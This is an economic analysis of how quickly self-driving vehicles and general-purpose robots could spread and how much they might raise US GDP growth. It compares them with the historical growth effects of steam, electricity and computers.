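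A fault in shared software can stop a whole fleet at once. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go cars stalled in Wuhan, stranding passengers in traffic. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports that regulators then stopped issuing new licences, so companies couldn't add cars or enter new cities. Waymo's cars in San Francisco had a similar but milder outage the previous December, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

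China's freeze on robotaxi approvals lasted about three months, until July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). China had also frozen approvals in late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested about taxi drivers' jobs.

American rules have mostly slowed individual projects. Federal regulators are examining how Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets safety standards. One obstacle for driverless trucks was a rule that a driver must set out warning triangles behind a truck stopped on the shoulder. In October 2026 regulators let companies use flashing beacons on the cab instead, despite opposition from truckers' and safety groups, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*.

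Finally, vehicles last a long time. Americans own about 290 million cars and light trucks and buy about 16 million new ones a year, so replacing them all would take about 18 years even if every new one drove itself. Robotaxi fleets could spread self-driving travel faster because each car carries riders farther. Waymo's roughly 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles each drive about 170 miles a day, about 90 of them with riders aboard, which is three times as far as an average car travels. Fewer cars could do the same work, at least outside rush hour, when many people need one at once.

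The United States has about 3 million tractor units, the front part of an articulated truck, and dealers sell around 200,000 new ones in a normal year. Aurora expected to operate 200 trucks by the end of 2026 and 1,000 by the end of 2027, and aims for 30,000 by 2030. Reaching that target in three years would mean adding almost 10,000 trucks a year, ten times the production rate it expected to reach in December 2026. Even then, only 1 percent of tractor units would be driverless.

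### A load from factory to shop

Suppose a factory near Dallas sells a trailer of washing powder to a supermarket chain in Houston.

A forklift driver loads the pallets, and someone secures them. A worker with a small tractor moves the trailer from the loading bay to a parking space in the yard. Then someone has to connect the brake lines, check the tyres and lights, and fuel the truck. If the factory isn't on an approved route, a human driver takes the load to a terminal near the highway.

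From there the driverless truck drives about 240 miles to Houston. It merges, changes lanes and makes room for vehicles on the shoulder. It can't change a tyre or push back a pallet that has slipped, so a crew has to go out when it breaks down.

At the other end, a person may drive the last few miles to the chain's distribution centre, where other people unload the trailer. The powder goes into storage until a shop orders it. Workers or machines pick the boxes for that shop and load them with other goods onto a smaller truck. Its driver takes them to the shop's back door, wheels cages of stock over the kerb, waits for a signature and collects the empty cages, and shop staff fill the shelves.

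If the powder came from Mexico, someone would also have to file customs papers. Software can prepare those, but the truck would still have to queue at the border, and an officer might open the trailer.

A driverless truck removes one large task from the chain. According to the American Transportation Research Institute, running a truck costs about $2.26 a mile, including about $1.00 for the driver's pay and benefits. On this trip, the driver would cost about $240 and everything else about $300. If a person still drove a fifth of the distance, the driverless truck would save at most $190, minus the cost of the driverless system and the two handovers.

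The saving is much larger on long trips. American truckers may drive for 11 hours before they have to take 10 hours off. The drive from Dallas to Los Angeles is about 1,440 miles, or 24 hours at 60 miles an hour. A driver working alone has to take two 10-hour breaks, so the trip takes about 44 hours. A driverless truck could make it in little more than a day, including refuelling. Loading time doesn't depend on distance, so it is a smaller share of a longer trip.

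### Warehouses

Faster trucks don't help much if they wait at full warehouses, but automation can speed up warehouses too. Amazon reports a 25 percent gain at its newer centres. The United States employs about 7 million people who move goods by hand, fill orders and shelves, pack boxes or drive forklifts. They earn an average of about $39,000 a year, and their total pay with benefits comes to about 1.2 percent of GDP. If they all became 25 percent more productive, companies would need 20 percent less of their labour for the same work, and by a rough calculation GDP would rise by about 0.24 percent.

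This assumes a small wholesaler could copy what Amazon did in buildings it designed around robots. About 40 percent of these people are stockers and order fillers, many of whom work in shops, where customers walk between the shelves. Robots that can handle varied objects could save much more labour.

### What driverless vehicles would add to GDP

The direct gain depends on how much the economy spends on drivers. The table uses rounded figures based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers for 2024.

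| Drivers | Number | Average pay | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy trucks | 2.1 million | $58,000 | $122 billion |
| Vans and light trucks | 1.5 million | $45,000 | $68 billion |
| Buses | 0.55 million | $45,000 | $25 billion |
| Taxis, shuttles and chauffeurs | 0.2 million | $39,000 | $8 billion |

These add up to about $220 billion, and benefits add roughly 30 percent. The survey leaves out the self-employed, including most Uber drivers and truckers who own their truck. A reasonable guess for them is $60 billion, which brings the total to about $350 billion, or 1.2 percent of GDP. This is somewhat too high as a measure of driving, because delivery drivers spend much of the day carrying parcels to doors.

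Jones and Tonetti's formula for infinite output gives the gain if driving became free and drivers took no other work. The table also shows the gain if drivers took other work, and if driving became two thirds cheaper instead of free.

| Rise in GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving is free, drivers take no other work | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Driving is free, drivers take other work | 1.7% | 2.4% |
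| Driving is two thirds cheaper, drivers take other work | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The last row is the most realistic, as Aurora's plans for 2030 show. The company aims for $5 billion in revenue from 30,000 trucks, or about $167,000 per truck. If each truck drove 200,000 miles a year and its owner paid for everything except the driving system, Aurora would earn about $0.83 a mile, not far below the $1.00 that a driver costs. At Aurora's target gross margin of 60 percent, the labour and equipment needed to provide the service would cost only about $0.33 a mile, and the rest would be gross profit. The economy would save about two thirds of the cost of a driver, even if shippers saw little of the saving at first.

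Running trucks day and night would add a little more. Payments for trucks and trailers come to about $0.39 a mile, and American articulated trucks drive nearly 200 billion miles a year. Doubling each truck's hours would cut these payments by less than half, because trucks wear out with distance as well as age. If it cut them by a quarter, the gain would be under 0.1 percent of GDP.

Fewer crashes could matter more. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration put the economic cost of American road crashes at $340 billion in 2019, or 1.6 percent of GDP. Much of the savings from preventing crashes wouldn't show up as growth, because a household that doesn't have to repair a dented car spends the money on something else, and GDP counts both. The clearest gain would come from people who would otherwise have been killed or too badly hurt to work. Lost work, including unpaid work at home,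 cost about 0.5 percent of GDP, so cutting it by 80 percent would add at most 0.4 percent. That would require nearly every car in the country to drive itself as safely as Waymo's do in the parts of cities where it operates.

Commuters would benefit the most in their daily lives. About 110 million Americans drive to work alone, for a little under an hour a day round trip, or about 23 billion hours a year in total. At half the average wage, that time is worth about $400 billion, or 1.4 percent of GDP, but GDP wouldn't include the value of being able to nap or watch a film on the way to work. If commuters spent a tenth of the time on paid work, total hours worked would rise by about 0.8 percent and GDP by about 0.5 percent.

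The direct gain already includes cheaper delivery, because a higher σ means that customers order more when the price falls, so adding it separately would count it twice. Some shoppers would also stop making their own trips to the shop, but GDP doesn't count that time either.

| Source of the gain | Rise in GDP | Extra growth over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Driving two thirds cheaper | 1.0% | 0.07 points a year |
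| Trucks running longer hours | 0.1% | under 0.01 |
| Fewer crashes | 0.4% | 0.03 |
| Paid work during the commute | 0.5% | 0.03 |
| More productive warehouses | 0.2% | 0.02 |
| Total | 2.2% | 0.15 |

An economy growing by 2 percent a year needs another 2 points to reach 4 percent, and the gain from self-driving vehicles would supply about a thirteenth of that. If driving became free and σ were 0.5, the total gain would be 3.6 percent, or 0.24 points a year. Extra investment in response to the higher productivity could raise that to nearly 0.4 points a year.

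Fifteen years is also optimistic for the crash and commuting gains, because both depend on replacing private cars. Without those gains, better warehouses and driverless trucks, vans, taxis and buses would add about 1.3 percent to GDP, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

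## How fast general-purpose robots can spread, and what they would add

Most physical jobs other than driving require handling objects, whereas a self-driving car has to avoid touching anything except the road. Those other jobs also account for far more of the country's wages. Employing American drivers costs about 1.2 percent of GDP, while all employees outside the cognitive occupations cost about 12 percent (61 million people at roughly $58,500 each, including benefits). General-purpose robots, which can switch between tasks without a redesign, might do this work. They needn't look human, and many are a pair of arms on wheels.

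### Why physical skill lags behind language and code

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that computers could match adults at checkers but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving around, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox (Rickard, *Moravec's Paradox*). Physical Intelligence, an American start-up that trains robots, gives the newer example of language models that can solve olympiad mathematics problems but can't write down the answer with a pencil. Even with today's money and data, robots lack a toddler's dexterity, according to *Physical Learning for Robotics* (Posa, 2025).

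Athletic robots can seem more capable than they are. Speakers at a Fortune conference warned that a humanoid robot that can do a backflip may still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water (Fortune, 2025). A backflip involves only the robot's own body and a flat floor, which engineers can model well. A glass is harder to model because it may be wet, thin or half full. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), notes that a robot can safely be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

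Training data for robots are also scarce. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), which would take a person more than a billion hours to read aloud. Generalist AI, a start-up with one of the largest collections of recorded robot handling, reported 270,000 hours in late 2025. People had been posting text online for decades, but no one had been building up a similar record of the forces in their fingertips.

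Many robots have no sense of touch, and cameras don't measure force, so these robots can't feel a key catch in a lock. Mistakes also add up over a long job. If a robot completes each step 95 percent of the time, it gets through a ten-step job without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time. A robot's mistakes can also be harder to undo than a chatbot's, because a user can delete a bad paragraph but the robot can't keep working with a bowl it has broken.

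Bara argues that movement needs vastly more computing than reasoning. That may be true, but two of the leading robot models have only about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language models. Developers keep them small partly because a robot has to react quickly. For now, data and reliability look like bigger obstacles than the total supply of chips.

### How developers train robots

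Most new systems are vision-language-action models. Developers start with a model already trained on images and text, so it can tell a mug from a bowl and interpret "put the mug in the sink". They then train it on recordings of robots at work. The model takes in camera images, the instruction and often the position of the robot's joints, and outputs the next short stretch of movement. The robot carries out some of that movement, then repeats the process with new images.

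Most of the recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer stores the images and movements. This is slow because an hour of data takes at least an hour of someone's time and ties up a robot. Developers usually collect extra recordings for each difficult task. Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of extra recordings for most of the household challenges it attempted in 2025.

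In simulation, thousands of virtual robots can practise at once, and their falls damage no hardware. This works well for walking, but less well for handling cloth or cables, whose behaviour is hard to simulate. NVIDIA, which sells simulation software, warns that a model trained and tested in the same simulated scene may simply have memorised the scene.

Video of people at work is far more plentiful than robot recordings, but it doesn't include the motor commands. Physical Intelligence (2026) reports that as its models grow, they get better at learning from such videos. Other developers train a model to predict how a video will continue and then derive the robot's movements from the prediction.

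Training on many tasks seems to help. Rivière and Denain describe a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts. On nearly every task, a model that had first learned many tasks did as well as or better than models trained only on that task.

### What researchers have measured

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four publicly available models on a real robot arm, which had to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Each model had first been trained on these objects. In 396 of about 990 runs, a person steered the same arm, which gave a fair standard for speed. The best model took about seven times as long per item as the person steering the arm, counting items it dropped and couldn't recover as very slow ones. A person using bare hands would have been faster still.

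Arkhangelskiy, who works for a robotics company, also surveyed 13 typical papers in the field. Most had only 10 to 20 trials per task, and none gave a margin of error, so small differences between robots in such papers mean little.

Robots do worse in unfamiliar conditions. *X2Real* (2026) tested four models in simulation. One of them, built by X2Real's own developers, completed 53.9 percent of tasks under conditions like those in training and 34.3 percent when the conditions changed. The robots often managed the early steps and then failed at the precise final ones.

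Models do worst on tasks they have had no extra training for. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), another simulated test, no general model succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on any task. When something covered or partly hid the object, they succeeded less than 20 percent of the time.

Changes in camera angle or in the starting position of the robot and objects usually cause more trouble than changes in lighting or background, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). This is a problem for robots that move around a home, because they will rarely stop in the same spot twice.

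These results may soon be out of date because robot models change quickly. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites a Google post from 17 November 2026 announcing a faster model for general-purpose robots.

### What companies have shown

Rivière and Denain collected the claims below from companies' demonstrations and reports. A company that makes its own video chooses the task, the room and which take to show.

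| Company and task | Success | Speed compared with a person | Shown in unfamiliar places? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure: sorting packages for an hour | 95% | a quarter | no |
| Physical Intelligence: household challenges | 52% on average | a fifth when using a key | no |
| Physical Intelligence: folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% (75% for jeans and other hard items) | a fifth on simple items | yes, in a new home |
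| Dyna: folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | 60% | yes, for folding in general |
| CATL: plugging connectors into battery packs | 99% | the same | no |

Robots are quickly getting better at household tasks. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for robots, including spreading peanut butter and opening a door with a key, and expected them to take years. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months. But a robot that succeeds about half the time isn't ready to work unsupervised.

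Dyna's claim that its robot folds napkins at 60 percent of human speed is doubtful. The robot folded a little over 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds, so the claim implies that a person takes a full minute to fold one. Dyna has better evidence from a commercial laundry, where its robots folded more than 200,000 towels in three months and 99 percent passed inspection.

Robots are furthest along in warehouses. Boston Dynamics' Stretch appears to unload boxes from containers faster than people do, although an employee has to bring it to the right place. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that robots in such warehouses are more than 99 percent reliable. Vulcan, Amazon's picking arm, reached only about 91 percent in early 2025.

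They also found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. Long hours make up for some of that. A robot that works 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed does five hours of human work a day, which over a year equals about one full-time job. The industrial calculation behind the fastest growth forecasts assumes that each robot does four full-time jobs.

### The robots already at work

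Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement, such as welding the same joint on every car. In its latest count, the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, found 5 million in use at the end of 2025, up 9 percent in a year (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, including 354,000 in China and almost 38,500 in the United States. The federation expects annual installations to grow about 7 percent a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

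Industrial robots cost about $31,000 each on average, judging by the $16.7 billion market value in IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) and the 542,000 installations in IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). Fitting a robot arm into a production line often costs more than the arm itself.

Factories may need only a limited number of robots of this kind. South Korea has 1,066 for every 10,000 factory workers, seven times the world average of 152, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). Its yearly installations have stayed at around 31,000 since 2019. Sales of professional service robots, which mostly carry goods, clean or do similar work outside factory production, are growing faster and rose 24 percent to almost 250,000 in 2025.

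### Humanoid robots, prices and targets

Humanoid sales are much smaller but growing much faster. The market research firm Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Mreža's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*. It counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 and expects over 50,000 for the year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026).

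Other counts for the same six months differ widely. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). A Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 for China alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), and the head of a Chinese industry body told reporters the figure was more than 40,000 (Liao, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). Definitions may explain part of the gap. The market leader, Agibot, also sells robots with a human-like torso on wheels, which its rival Unitree says aren't humanoids.

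Few of these humanoid robots do physical work that people would otherwise do. According to Counterpoint figures in El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), a third went into entertainment, 27 percent into research and data collection, 19 percent into guiding visitors, 12.8 percent into manufacturing and 4.9 percent into logistics. Smart Analytics Global says more than 70 percent went to "industrial and commercial" uses, but that category could include robots that greet visitors in shopping centres.

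Robots differ in price as well as ability. Rivière and Denain list a Unitree humanoid at $13,500, 1X's household robot Neo at $20,000 or $500 a month, and Figure's humanoid at $130,000.

Tesla has so far fallen far short of its robot targets. In March 2025 Elon Musk said the company aimed to build about 5,000 of its Optimus robots that year and 50,000 the next. Counterpoint puts Tesla's share of the 2025 total at nearly 5 percent, or just under 800 robots. By Smart Analytics Global's count, all the non-Chinese makers together shipped fewer than 600 in the first half of 2026, though such counts may miss robots that Tesla builds for its own use. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, planned in 2011 to have a million robots within three years, but five years later it had about 40,000.

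Forecasts can also be too low. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 humanoids to 50,000, according to Chloe Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026). Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 worldwide in 2026 and half a million in 2030, or growth of about 70 percent a year.

### Motors, magnets and batteries

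If a country wanted 1.3 million humanoids a year, the hardest parts to get would probably be actuators, the units of motor, gears and sensors that move each joint. Tesla's Optimus has 28 in its body, not counting the hands, so 1.3 million robots like it would need about 36 million. The world's 600,000 new industrial robots a year, with about six joints each, need only about 3.6 million. Some humanoid joints also use precision screws that few firms can grind.

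Each robot's motors contain perhaps 3.5 kilograms of rare-earth magnets, so 1.3 million robots would need about 4,600 tonnes, or 2 percent of world production. The quantity is manageable, but China makes about 90 percent of these magnets. When it began requiring export licences for some of them in April 2025, Musk said the requirement was affecting Optimus.

Battery life limits robots more than battery supply does. At 2.3 kilowatt-hours each, 1.3 million robots would need about 0.3 percent as much battery capacity as electric cars already use. But even the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a charge, so a legged robot that works 20 hours a day has to swap batteries or stay plugged in. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours.

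### When robots could do a tenth of physical work

The United States has about 61 million employees in physical occupations. At 1,800 hours a year each, they work about 110 billion hours. Doing a tenth of that work, or 11 billion hours, would take about 3 million robots if each worked 20 hours a day at half human speed, which would match the work of about two people. Most tests show robots working more slowly than that.

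Suppose American employers receive 10,000 useful general-purpose robots in 2026 and each lasts eight years. That number is generous, because by Counterpoint's figures factories and logistics firms worldwide will get only about 9,000 humanoids this year.

| Growth in deliveries per year | Increase in deliveries by then | Year robots reach 10% of physical hours | Deliveries in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
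| 100% | 256-fold | 2034 | 2.6 million |
| 50% | 130-fold | 2038 | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 87-fold | 2046 | 0.9 million |
| 10% | 55-fold | 2068 | 0.5 million |

The growth rate matters most. With 50 percent growth, starting with ten times as many robots would move the date from 2038 to 2032. If each robot did the work of only one person, the date would be 2040.

### What earlier production booms suggest

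American factories made about 4,000 cars in 1900 and 181,000 in 1910, an increase of 46 percent a year. Growth slowed to 26 percent a year over the next decade. Ford grew faster than the industry, raising output from about 10,700 cars in 1909 to 501,000 in 1916, or 73 percent a year, while cutting the price of the Model T by more than half.

The fastest expansion came in the Second World War, when the United States went from building about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944, an average of one doubling a year. The government paid for many of the factories and bought the planes, and carmakers stopped making cars for civilians. Growth had slowed to 12 percent by 1944.

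Electric cars are probably the closest comparison. Worldwide sales grew from about 120,000 in 2012 to 17 million in 2024, roughly 50 percent a year for 12 years. That is almost exactly the expansion that the 2038 date requires. None of these industries doubled its output every year for eight years, so meeting the 2034 date would be unprecedented.

But all of them were selling something that already worked. Buyers knew what a car was for, and electric cars drove on the same roads. If robots don't become reliable enough for ordinary employers until 2031, every date in the table will be five years later.

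AI could also bring the dates forward by speeding up research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It predicts smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Robotics is one of these fields, because robots have to be tested in real kitchens and factories, at least until simulations improve.

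### What robots would add to GDP growth

Employers spend about 1.2 percent of GDP on a tenth of physical hours, roughly as much as on all driving. Two average physical workers cost their employer about $117,000 a year with benefits. Suppose one robot replaces them for a third of that, or $39,000 a year, including repairs and human help, and the two workers find other jobs. If robots took over a tenth of physical hours at that cost, GDP would rise by 0.9 percent at σ = 0.3 and 1.0 percent at σ = 0.5, by the method used for driving. Extra investment could raise the gain to about 1.6 percent.

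A gain of 0.9 percent over the 12 years to 2038 averages only 0.08 percentage points of growth a year, but most of it would come at the end. If deliveries grow by 50 percent a year, robots' share of physical hours rises from 8 to 12 percent in 2038 alone, which adds about 0.4 points to growth that year. Robots would add 0.8 points in 2034 if deliveries double every year, 0.2 points in 2046 if they grow by 25 percent a year, and 0.1 points in 2068 if they grow by 10 percent a year.

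If deliveries kept growing by 50 percent after 2038, the robots and the extra investment would add more than two points a year from 2041, enough to push an economy growing at 2 percent past 4 percent. But robots would run out of physical work to take over around 2044, so growth would fall back after about three years above 4 percent, unless robots also made it much cheaper to build more robots, as the explosive-growth forecasts assume.

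At this price, robots alone couldn't quite keep growth at 4 percent for ten years. Taking over all physical work within a decade would require about 30 million robots, plus replacements for those that wear out. That would raise GDP by only about 18 percent including the extra investment, or 1.7 percentage points a year. If a robot cost only a tenth as much as the workers it replaced, taking over about three quarters of physical hours would be enough to keep growth at 4 percent.

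These figures assume that replaced workers find other jobs at similar pay. Finding such jobs would be much harder if AI were taking over office work in the same years.

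## How quickly steam, electricity and computers raised growth

A robot industry that was doing a tenth of physical work by 2038 would have grown quickly by past standards. Steam, electricity and computers are the usual examples of general-purpose technologies, which spread across most of the economy. Each took 25 to 100 years to go from its key invention to its largest effect on growth.

Growth accounting can measure how much steam engines, electrical equipment and computers raised growth by treating them as a separate kind of capital. These machines add to growth when each worker has more of them, and when they become cheaper to make or run. They can also produce spillovers, which are gains that other firms make by rearranging their work around the machines.

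contribution to growth = (machines' share of income × growth of machines per worker) + (their suppliers' share of output × suppliers' TFP growth) + spillovers

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how much steam raised growth in Britain. From 1850 to 1870, steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year and steam engines earned about 1.2 percent of national income, so the extra engines added 0.06 percentage points to annual growth. Cheaper steam power added another 0.06 points, and railways, which ran entirely on steam, added 0.26, for a total of 0.38.

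The table compares this with the peaks for electricity and computers. The electricity figure comes from Crafts (2001), *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, and the computer figure from the Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

| Technology | Key invention | Peak effect | Years in between | Contribution at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | Watt's improved engine, 1769 | 1850–70 | 80 to 100 | 0.38 points a year |
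| Electricity (United States) | First central power stations, early 1880s | 1919–29 | about 40 | 0.98 |
| Computers and telecoms (United States) | Microprocessor, about 1970 | 1996–2001 | about 25 | 1.79 |

Steam, electricity and computers each added less than the 2 percentage points a year that an economy growing at 2 percent would need to reach 4. Each successive technology raised growth sooner and had a higher peak contribution, although part of the increase in the peaks comes from better statistics. American statisticians count a faster computer as a larger quantity of computing equipment, and nobody has made the same adjustment for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points to the computer figures for the years before 1995.

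### Steam stayed expensive for 60 years

In 1830, six decades after James Watt's patent, British steam engines supplied 160,000 horsepower, the same as waterwheels, and made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital. Mill owners had little reason to switch to steam, because in Manchester textile mills it cost about £20 per horsepower a year in 1830, the same as in 1800. Crafts cites an estimate that national income in 1800 would have been only 0.1 percent lower if Watt had never improved the engine.

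Engineers then learned to build boilers that could stand higher pressure, which cut the coal an engine burned by more than half. The yearly cost fell to £8 by 1870, and steam horsepower rose about 13-fold in 40 years. Even then, mining and cotton used almost half of that power, while farms and most services used hardly any. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) also dates steam's real arrival to the high-pressure engines after 1850.

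Railways spread much faster. The first major line opened in 1830, by 1855 the network was worth 30 percent of a year's GDP, and the railways' contribution to growth peaked within 40 years. Victorian investors could build physical equipment quickly once it clearly worked.

### Why factories had to be rebuilt for electricity

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling. Belts carried the motion from the shafts to each machine. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, even if material then had to travel back and forth across the building. The walls had to be strong enough to hold the shafts, and a repair in one department could stop the whole factory.

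Owners at first used electric motors to turn the old shafts, often with one motor for each group of machines. This saved some energy but left the building and layout unchanged. The large gains came when engineers gave every machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed shafts, so firms could build light, single-storey plants, set the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the change to individual motors from 1880 to 1930.

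Factory owners were slow to electrify because keeping an old plant that still worked was cheaper than replacing it. According to David (1990), electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half.

In the 1920s firms finally built the new electrified plants. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for some three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 main branches, so a few industries can't explain the increase. Other conditions also helped. Power companies had cut their rates, and the end of mass immigration had pushed industrial wages, relative to other prices, 50 to 70 percent above their level of a decade earlier.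 Firms therefore had strong reasons to save labour just as they were building.

It is hard to say how much of the surge came from electricity. Productivity growth rose more in industries that adopted separate motors faster, and David and Wright use this to credit the motors with 2.4 points a year of manufacturing's TFP growth. Manufacturing was about 30 percent of GDP, so Crafts counts this as 0.7 points for the whole economy. Without those 0.7 points, electricity's contribution in the 1920s would fall from 0.98 points to about 0.3.

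Crafts later questioned that spillover in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017), which presents new estimates for 38 sectors and rejects the claim that spillovers from inventions such as electricity drove productivity growth. The paper found gains in many unglamorous sectors, including construction, farming and food. The 0.98 is therefore best read as an upper estimate, and the true figure could be little higher than steam's.

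### Computers in the late 1990s

Oliner and Sichel's figures, as Crafts reproduces them, show that information technology was already adding to American productivity growth in 1987, when the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The table splits growth in American output per hour into the part that came from making and using computers, software and telecoms equipment, and the part from everything else.

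| Points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, software and telecoms | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Growth of output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Even when computers seemed to be doing little for growth, they added more to it than steam did at its peak. Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected so much from computers so soon, when income from the equipment was only about 3 percent of total income.

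The table also shows why estimates of the computer boom differ so much. Computers accounted for 1.8 points of growth in the late 1990s, but they had already been contributing 0.9 points, so they sped growth up by only about 0.9 points. The often-quoted boost of "about one point" is this acceleration. A forecast that AI will lift growth from 2 to 4 percent therefore implies an acceleration about twice as large as the one computers caused, and one that lasts longer.

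Frey notes that output per hour grew by roughly 3 percent a year through the late 1990s and early 2000s. From 2005 to 2019 it grew by about 1.5 percent a year. John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found in 2014 that the slowdown had begun before the recession of 2007–09, mostly in industries that make information technology or use a lot of it. Those industries had made their one-time gain, and growth returned to normal even though computers kept improving.

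### The productivity J-curve

All three technologies made firms reorganise. According to the IMF (2025), steam moved workers into factories, electricity brought new production lines, and computers changed how offices were run. Firms spend money on reorganising before they see the benefits, and most of that spending isn't counted as investment in GDP. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve.

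Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $10 million of services a year. It buys new software, and five employees spend a year redesigning procedures and training the others. Sales fall to $9.5 million. Statisticians count the software as investment but not the new procedures, so they record a 5 percent fall in output per worker, although the firm has made something valuable. The next year the five return to their usual work, and the better procedures lift sales to $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 16 percent, which exaggerates the improvement.

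A whole economy goes through the same dip and rebound in measured productivity if many firms reorganise at once. When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson included the unmeasured investment that accompanied American computers and software, their estimate of total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official level. That gap built up over decades, so it raises estimated growth by a few tenths of a percentage point a year.

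The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss a new technology after a few years of flat growth, but the amount of growth it can hide depends on how fast uncounted investment grows. To hide one point of growth every year for five years, that investment would have to rise by about 5 percent of GDP over that period, which is more than the United States spends on research and development.

### Why growth stayed near 2 percent

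American income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year as these technologies spread, but productivity growth varied widely. Robert Gordon's estimates, which Bakker and colleagues report, put growth in total factor productivity at 0.46 percent a year from 1890 to 1920, 1.89 percent from 1920 to 1970 and 0.64 percent from 1970 to 2014. Growth in income per person varied much less, partly because Americans took some of the middle period's gains as shorter working weeks, and because more women took paid jobs after 1970.

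During that wave, US GDP grew by an average of about 4.5 percent a year from 1959 to 1969. But the population was growing by 1.3 percent a year, so income per person rose by only a little over 3 percent a year. With today's slower population growth, GDP growth of 4 percent a year would require income per person to grow faster than it did in the 1960s.

One explanation for long-run growth of 2 percent a year is that ideas get harder to find, and each great invention only made up for this. Matt Clancy gives a simple version in *The Great Inflection?*, his 2023 debate with Besiroglu. Suppose technological progress requires many tasks, none of which researchers can skip, and each takes 1 percent more hours every year. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks, those tasks get 1 percent more labour. This offsets the increase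 in hours needed, so growth stays at 2 percent.

In an extension of Clancy's example, growth would take about 34 years to double to 4 percent if machines took over 3 percent of the remaining tasks each year. If they took over 8 percent a year, it would take nine years.

The other explanation is that weak links spread each gain over decades, and that a new machine accounts for little spending by the time it is used everywhere. Steam fits this well. It added only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth from 1830 to 1850, 0.4 at its peak, and 0.2 again after 1870, so it could hardly have changed the growth trend.

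The history of steam in Britain fits poorly with the idea that growth needs a succession of new technologies just to stay steady. If that were true, British growth should have slowed when steam faded and electricity had barely started. Some economists have claimed that it did, but Crafts finds that the loss from steam was only around 0.1 percentage points of total factor productivity (TFP) growth, too small to cause a slump. The American record fits the idea better. Productivity growth slowed after 1970 even though computers supplied half of the growth in output per hour from 1974 to 1990, and it might have slowed further without them.

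Growth accounting can't measure how much new machines raised growth, because it doesn't show what firms would have done without them. When American firms bought computers in the early 1990s, the contribution of all other equipment and buildings to growth fell from 0.36 to 0.06 percentage points a year. Some spending on computers may have replaced other investment. If so, growth without computers would have been lower, but by less than their measured contribution.

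The explanations are compatible, and Clancy's example combines them, since no task can be skipped and each gets harder. Both imply that automating tasks much faster than in the past would raise growth. Clancy points out that high wages have always been an incentive to automate, and that a large increase in research has not sped up growth. Besiroglu answers that older machines each took over a small part of production and required costly changes everywhere else, whereas a general AI system could take over many tasks at once.

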